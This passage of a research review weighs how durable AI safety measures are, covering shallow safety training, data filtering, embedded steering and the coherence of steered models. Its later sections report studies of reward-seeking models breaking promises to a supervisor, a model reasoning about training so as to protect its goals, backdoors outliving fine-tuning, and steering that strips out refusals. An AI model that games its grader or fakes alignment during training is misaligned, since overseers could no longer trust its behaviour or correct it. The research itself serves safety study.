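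However, even when a change in behaviour is shallow, the model's activations can still indicate that an answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took harmful answers, inserted the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and read the model's activations at those tokens. The signs of harm became clearer the further the answer had gone. The training design also affects how shallow the change is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request and writes down a decision before it answers. This model differs from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision.

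The other hypothesis concerns the amount of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. In their analysis, a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from it ≈ constant.

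If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, new data would disturb the model's fit to the safety data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. This happens only during further training, so a model whose weights stay fixed doesn't drift back towards pretraining.

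They also reported that models with more safety training reverted faster when later training opposed it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead found that models returned rapidly to their starting point however long the first round of training had lasted. In both cases, more training of the same kind didn't make the behaviour more durable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces much of the reversion to the training examples that differ most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted. A fine-tuning service might therefore limit the reversion by choosing which of its customers' examples to train on.

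Dataset size can't be the whole explanation. The theorem assumes the model learns from all its data together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and can have an influence out of proportion to the size of its dataset. Some behaviours learned from small datasets are also very persistent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which otherwise supports the view that safety training is shallow, cites experiments in which deliberately implanted backdoors (hidden responses to a secret trigger) survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, possibly because later training rarely includes the trigger and so does little to change the response.

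### Leaving the knowledge out

If people can easily remove added caution, a developer might instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) ranks data curation as the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model.

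Filtering isn't much help with caution, though. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. A developer who filtered out everything about drug doses would get an assistant that couldn't answer the question about blood-pressure tablets at all.

Even for knowledge, filtering guarantees less than it seemed to. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost immediately. One example is a model with two weights, a and b. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a · b · x.

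The output is always 0, and reveals nothing about the answer, if a = 0 and b = 1 or if both weights are 0. From a = 0 and b = 1, a single training step of size 1 makes both weights equal to 1, and the model is then always right. From a = b = 0 it never learns, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, which is 0. The first version therefore has no tamper resistance and the second resists this attack completely, although their outputs are identical when released.

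Rosati and colleagues also retested two 6.9-billion-parameter language models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained both on questions about hazardous biology, then repeated the test after rewriting the filtered model's weights in a way that took little computation and left all its original answers unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
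|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewriting closed the gap on the training questions and more than halved it on the new ones. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of roughly 2 to 5 points, so the 6-point gap that remains on the new questions could be noise or a real benefit of filtering. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering can be useful but can't certify tamper resistance by itself. That fits these numbers better than their earlier suggestion that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance.

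### Steering written into the weights

A developer who wants a published model to include steering can embed it in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether embedded steering survives ordinary fine-tuning by later users. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and made two edits, one that shortened answers and one that suppressed refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights, using either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or RLHF. The table shows average answer length in tokens when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

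| Model | Before steering | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| **Mean** | **107.8** | **60.7** | **68.6** | **59.4** |

On average, supervised fine-tuning left most of the shortening in place, but the results varied by model. The three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, Qwen lost most of the effect, and SOLAR lost all of it. Some of the Llama result may come from the fine-tuning data rather than from steering. Glass and colleagues measured how RLHF changed answer length in unsteered models (the mean fell only to 95.9 tokens), but they report no such measurement for supervised fine-tuning.

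The suppression of refusals was less durable. Steering cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. The rate was still only 7% after RLHF, but supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%. The researchers estimate that only about one in a thousand of the supervised examples, or roughly 260, contained a refusal.

Glass and colleagues conclude that embedded steering wears off where later training opposes it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of refusals in the data. The results also don't show that RLHF generally weakens the steering less, because the RLHF run used different data, a lower learning rate and fewer updates.

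Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit to the weights, even where the old behaviour had fully returned. To see how this can happen, take a simplified case in which 100 internal signals all indicate a harmful request, but refusal depends on only one of them, through a weight of 1. Steering sets that weight to 0. If later examples reward refusing, gradient descent raises all 100 weights by 0.01 each, which restores the whole effect while undoing only 1% of the edit. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the real models recovered, and their measure would miss a nonlinear reversal. Still, a developer can't confirm that steering works by checking that the edit is still there, and has to retest the behaviour after each round of training.

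The experiment doesn't show whether embedded steering or trained behaviour is more durable, because it included no models trained to answer briefly or trained not to refuse. A fair test would bring two copies of a model to the same answer length, one by an embedded edit and one by fine-tuning, then give both the same further training.

Glass and colleagues prefer to keep the steering outside the weights when a provider can run steering code, because the provider can recompute the vector after each fine-tuning. That is good advice for a company with a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't help a developer whose users run the model themselves.

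### A parallel from watermarks

Text watermarks allow a closer comparison, because the same rule can be built into the sampler or trained into the weights. In a common version, the sampler uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens in a text. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 is strong evidence of a watermark.

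When the sampler adds the watermark, a user can avoid it by running the model with a normal sampler. In 2023, Gu and colleagues tried to solve this by training models to imitate the output of watermarking samplers. The trained models produced detectable watermarks under normal sampling, so the watermarking behaviour was now in the weights. But further fine-tuning on normal text removed the watermark.

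Casper and colleagues describe newer watermarks that consist of unusual learned behaviours or patterns in the weights, and note that designers still struggle to make them both robust and hard to notice. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove labels from the weights by fine-tuning or editing the model. Moving the rule into the weights therefore protects it from users who change the sampler, but not from users who retrain the model, even for an unrelated purpose.

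### When easy removal is an advantage

A behaviour that is hard to remove is a problem if it turns out to be a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not recall in the same way.

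The faulty GPT-4o was a trained model, so training doesn't prevent a quick correction as long as the developer serves every copy. An inference-time layer allows a more precise correction, because the developer can switch off a steering vector or correct a reward model without changing the rest of the system. Going back to an old model gives up every improvement in the new version.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't impose either kind of correction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that users may never adopt an update, and that other developers who build on the model inherit its flaws. But a separate layer lets users correct a mistake themselves. Suppose the medical assistant is so cautious that it won't tell a nurse the maximum daily dose of a common drug. The hospital can stop loading the steering vector or LoRA file that causes the caution, but if the caution is in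 the main weights, it has to retrain the model and may weaken caution it wanted to keep.

Developers can start with one arrangement and switch to another later. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that a developer can find problems and adjust its safeguards before publishing the weights. The medical assistant's developer could use best-of-n sampling to keep the assistant cautious while hosting it, correct the reward model as clinicians report mistakes, and train the corrected behaviour into the weights shortly before release.

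## Whether a steered model acts as one consistent agent

The medical assistant might give the same answer to each question if its caution were moved from a sampler into the weights. But people use an assistant over many messages, and if at noon it warns a user against doubling a dose and at six it schedules the doubled dose, it isn't acting as one agent.

### What coherence means

An agent is coherent if one stable objective can describe its choices across turns and situations. This requires each outcome to have a single score that does not change with the wording or timing of the question.

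Decision theory gives conditions under which such scores exist. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Suppose an assistant choosing what advice to give prefers "see a doctor" to "wait", "wait" to "halve the dose", and "halve the dose" to "see a doctor". These preferences are not transitive, so no set of scores can fit all three.

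Language models choose with probabilities, so the objective has to account for those probabilities too. Any behaviour on a single prompt meets this requirement, because working backwards through the reward formula always gives some reward that makes the behaviour optimal. The requirement tests consistency only when the same outcome comes up in more than one situation. For example, if the assistant's answers at noon imply that a doubled dose is worth 2 points less than the normal one, its answers at six should imply the same difference.

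Researchers who study steering often use "coherence" to mean the quality of the text, rather than whether the model acts as one consistent agent. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a judge model to score text from 0 to 100 for fluency, structure and grammar. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used a five-point scale. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, while it answered exam questions. Coherence averaged 3.89, compared with 4.94 when a prompt asked for the same styles, and accuracy was 73% instead of 87%.

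Those losses are serious, and a model whose text becomes incoherent can't pursue any objective. But the replies at noon and at six could both get full marks for fluency.

### Which parts make up the agent

The answer also depends on whether the agent is the weights alone or the weights together with their sampler and reward model. For someone using a hosted assistant, the agent is the whole system, because the whole system picks the reply. Someone who downloads only the weights gets a different agent. In the three-answer example, 60% of users get advice to double their tablets from the base model, compared with about 7% from the same weights with an exact sampler at β = 0.5.

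The base model's tendencies and the reward favour different answers here, but exact sampling combines them into one objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. At β = 1, if one answer scores one point more than another, steering multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. This factor is the same for a message at noon and one at six. If the developer installs a new reward model at three o'clock, the objective changes. Retraining a policy between the two messages would have the same effect.

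The developer chooses a steering vector's direction and strength, but the vector has no objective of its own. Only experiments can show whether the steered model behaves as though it had a single goal.

### Consistency from one step to the next

At each token, the exact sampling rule multiplies the base model's probability by exp(change in soft value / β), where soft value summarizes the exponentiated rewards of all the ways the answer might end. When these factors are multiplied over a whole answer, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave exp(reward/β)/Z. Every token is therefore sampled under the same objective, however long the answer is.

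Poor estimates of soft value break this property. Suppose the assistant can open its reply in two ways. Opening A begins a detailed explanation of how the drug works. If the base model finishes it, the explanation is excellent one time in ten (reward 2) and confusing otherwise (reward 0). Opening B always leads to standard advice (reward 1). The base model uses the two openings equally often, and β = 1.

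The exact rule compares average exponentiated rewards. These are 0.1 · 7.389 + 0.9 · 1 ≈ 1.64 for A and 2.72 for B, so it picks A with probability 1.64 / (1.64 + 2.72) ≈ 38%. A rule that exponentiates the average reward instead gives A exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 and picks it 31% of the time. A rule that ignores future rewards picks A 50% of the time, as the base model does.

The average-reward rule incorrectly predicts the system's own later behaviour. It evaluates opening A as if the base model will finish alone, but the sampler will steer the ending too, which raises the chance of an excellent explanation from 10% to 45%. As a result, the system avoids A too often. The blind rule errs in the opposite direction, and the system starts too many explanations that end badly.

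We can measure the inconsistency these mistakes cause by using the reward formula in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour. If the confusing explanation is set at 0 points, the overall behaviour of all three rules correctly implies 2 points for the excellent explanation, but the rules imply different scores for the standard advice.

| Rule | Picks opening A | Implied reward for standard advice | The same, when choosing between finished answers |
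|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value | 38% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average reward | 31% | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Blind to the future | 50% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Under either faulty rule, the value of standard advice depends on whether the system has to look ahead, so no single objective fits both situations. Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer estimates average rewards, so decoding with it can have this flaw. Errors in a learned scorer could add other inconsistencies that vary by topic.

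Best-of-n is consistent in a weaker sense. It never picks a draft over one with a higher score, so its ranking of outcomes is stable, but the strength of its apparent preferences, measured by the gaps between implied rewards, depends on the base model's probabilities. For the three answers about tablets, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best-of-4 probabilities imply rewards of 0, 2.1 and 2.8. If the base probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the implied rewards would be 0, 4.4 and 7.4. This weaker consistency is probably good enough for many purposes.

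The points above concern a single reply. A sampler that scores each message separately doesn't check whether the schedule at six contradicts the warning at noon. A reward model that reads the whole conversation could at least penalize the contradiction when it appears. Avoiding it in advance would require value estimates that cover later turns, including user messages that the sampler doesn't control.

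### Steering through a long conversation

Herbster and colleagues tested whether the effect of activation steering lasts over several turns. In one set of conversations, steering had to restore honesty. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt saying it had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructing it to deflect questions about the mistake. A second copy of the model played the user and asked about a different aspect of the mistake in each of five turns. In another set, a distressed user sought support over ten turns from an assistant prompted to be dismissive, and steering had to restore compassion.

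The paper compares three ways of applying a steering vector. The usual method adds it to the activations at every token. The other two act only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. One moves those activations to a fixed target on the right side. The other reflects them across the boundary, so activations further from the boundary are moved further.

All three methods restored the wanted trait throughout the conversations. In the compassion conversations, however, the text became less fluent over the ten turns with the constant vector, while its fluency held steady with the selective methods. The constant vector also produced the most repetition in both sets. A single-turn test would have understated these problems. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, which may be why small defects build up.

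This is encouraging for steering, but it is evidence about a trait rather than a full objective. The judge scored each turn for honesty or compassion, and nobody checked whether the assistant's plans and recommendations were consistent with each other. An assistant can be compassionate in two messages and still give incompatible advice. The reference points were prompted versions of the same model, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a model fine-tuned for honesty would have been steadier.

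Herbster and colleagues also tested steering that conflicted with a model's goal. In the game Among Us, models playing impostors have to deceive the crew to win. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one selective method and 80% with the other. The impostors were still instructed to win, and the win rates don't show whether they stopped trying or kept trying but played badly. If they kept trying, the steered model would be safer because its goal of winning and its steered honesty worked against each other.

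### When the push stops

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested a much shorter intervention called prefix steering. They applied an ordinary steering direction to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. On four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some cases.

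In one example, steering the model at a single token made it open with "Sorry", and it then refused a request for drug-synthesis instructions. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. But that finding doesn't explain why brief steering also affected how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem, after a stretch of reasoning.

Part of the explanation may be that a steered token can act like an instruction. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for one head and with the surrounding activations held fixed, shifting an existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. It is less clear how the influence lasts through a whole answer. Steering might change a lasting internal state, or it might change the early text, which then shapes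 the later text, and their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

In either case, the steering and the base model conflict only briefly, and then the model's own tendency to continue as it began keeps the answer consistent. This suits a single answer but could be fragile over a conversation, because a new message from the user may trigger a different tendency when no steering is left to oppose it. Zhu and Zhu suggest testing longer texts and tasks that need control at several stages.

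### When the model pulls back

A model can also resist steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary subjects while boosting an internal feature for an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then stopped, said it had made a mistake, and returned to probability.

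Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of the steered trials. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The 3.8% figure leaves out any recovery that the model didn't announce, so total resistance could be higher.

The off-topic text alone was enough to prompt a correction, so the restart does not have to mean that the model detected interference with its own activations. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into a fresh, unsteered run, the model corrected itself 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Continued steering made corrections less frequent.

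The improvement after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text that followed a real correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the steered model instead continued from a supplied on-topic passage of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. Relevant text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, if it helps more than ordinary on-topic text does, or the model may counteract the steering internally.

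In this experiment, the base model's tendency to answer the question sometimes overcame nonsensical steering. A developer would want this resistance if an attacker were steering the model, but not if the steering vector were the source of the assistant's caution. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish the two cases. They didn't test steering towards caution or honesty, so we don't know whether a medical assistant steered this way would stop giving careful advice and go back to recommending a double dose.

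Users might be able to encourage a steered model to return to the task. When the model was instructed to stop and get back on track whenever its answer strayed, the share of answers with an explicit restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they were no more likely to succeed than before.

Prefix steering and resistance to steering both depend at least partly on the model's tendency to respond to its own earlier text. That tendency can make the effect of a developer's brief steering last for the rest of an answer, and it can also undo steering that has made the answer odd. A steered model's consistency therefore depends a good deal on whether the base model would naturally continue the wanted behaviour.

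### Consistent preferences in the weights

Training might avoid this conflict by giving the weights one character that the model shows in every context. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it can. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the resulting improvements appeared on dozens of benchmarks, extended beyond the subjects used in training, and persisted under adversarial pressure.

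Mazeika and colleagues looked more directly for a single set of preferences. They asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

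The researchers also ran a test that resembles the choice between two openings. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting states and two final ones. For example, one start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If a model treats the starting states as means to an end, its preferences between them should follow from how much it values the endings. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared with unrealistic probabilities, so the models were probably relying on what they had learned about how such situations usually turn out.

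These results concern stated preferences, which may not determine what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but the models' choices could still differ from their rankings in many cases. Averaging over the two orders in which options are presented can also hide an inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent.

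Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though nobody had asked for either preference. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another because the models share pretraining data. If so, a base model steered by a sampler may already have fairly coherent preferences, and the reward has to outweigh them wherever the two differ.

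### A consistent goal that nobody wanted

Reinforcement learning can add a more specific goal, which is to do whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that has learned this goal is a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that shares the developer's aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows what its developer values or what the grader rewards. They used an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task,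 and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

*Share of trials in which the model broke its promise.*

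A single objective, doing what the grader rewards, accounts for most of the late checkpoint's behaviour in both columns, even though the checkpoint would look wildly inconsistent if judged by its attitude to promises. The same objective fits the early checkpoint much less well. So on this task, further training seems to have made the model more coherent while making its honesty depend on what it expected a grader to reward.

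The pattern extended beyond one task, though it was not universal. Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents assigned the grader and another authority opposite preferences on harmless points of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was more sensitive to what the grader wanted, with an average shift in the grader's favour of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

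Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but follow simple habits of politeness in chat. Such a model would be coherent within each setting but not across them, so its behaviour in a new setting would be hard to predict.

Best-of-n also selects for a grader's approval by design, but its grader is a separate reward model, which the developer can examine, test on Welsh questions and replace. The objective of a reward-seeking policy lies in the weights' predictions about what some grader would reward. If no grader is present, as Højmark and colleagues note, the policy has no approval to track, and its behaviour is no longer tied to what the developer intended. A policy that works out afresh for each task what the grader would reward can change its behaviour as soon as the answer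 seems to change, so Millidge's argument that learned policies stay close to earlier behaviour offers little reassurance here.

### Why such goals spread and how they might last

A trick for passing one coding exercise earns reward only on that exercise, whereas working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make this reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, varied training, the obvious way to make a model's caution carry over to new inputs, would also make reward-seeking more likely.

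Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the question more generally by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers confirmed it in experiments on different models and reinforcement learning pipelines. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one about variety, most of which have so far been qualitative.

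A goal might also influence the training that shapes it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training, and the researchers hadn't tried to produce the behaviour.

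In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it took to be its developers'. A model could use the same reasoning to protect a bad goal by behaving well during training so that the goal wouldn't be changed, then acting on it after release. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit most likely grew out of reward-seeking and related reasoning during reinforcement learning.

A base model whose weights stay fixed under a sampler can't preserve a goal by choosing its outputs carefully, because those outputs don't alter its weights. It could do so if the developer later distils the sampler's answers into the model, because those answers then become training data.

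### Coherence without safety, and safety without coherence

Coherence and safety are separate properties. The late o3 checkpoint was fairly coherent on the promise task, and it broke its promises whenever that seemed advantageous. The medical assistant would be incoherent if it refused every question about doses in the morning and answered them all correctly in the afternoon, because no single objective would explain its behaviour, but it wouldn't harm anyone with bad advice. Making an agent more coherent helps if its objective is good, but it also makes an agent with a bad objective pursue it in more situations.

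None of these experiments compares a steered model with a trained one on the same series of connected choices. Herbster and colleagues compared steering with prompting, while Mazeika and colleagues and Højmark and colleagues studied models without steering. For a direct comparison, researchers could build a reward-guided sampler and a trained policy from the same base model and reward model, adjust them until they were equally cautious on single messages, and perhaps add a version with a steering vector.

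Each system would then choose among the same medical outcomes in different settings: in the first message and the fortieth, in chat and on a prescription form, and in choices that do and don't require looking ahead. For each system, the researchers would fit one set of rewards to part of its choices and use those rewards to predict the rest. The system with the smaller prediction errors would be the more coherent one. Clinicians would have to judge the fitted rewards separately, since a system that consistently preferred the doubled dose would do very well on this test.
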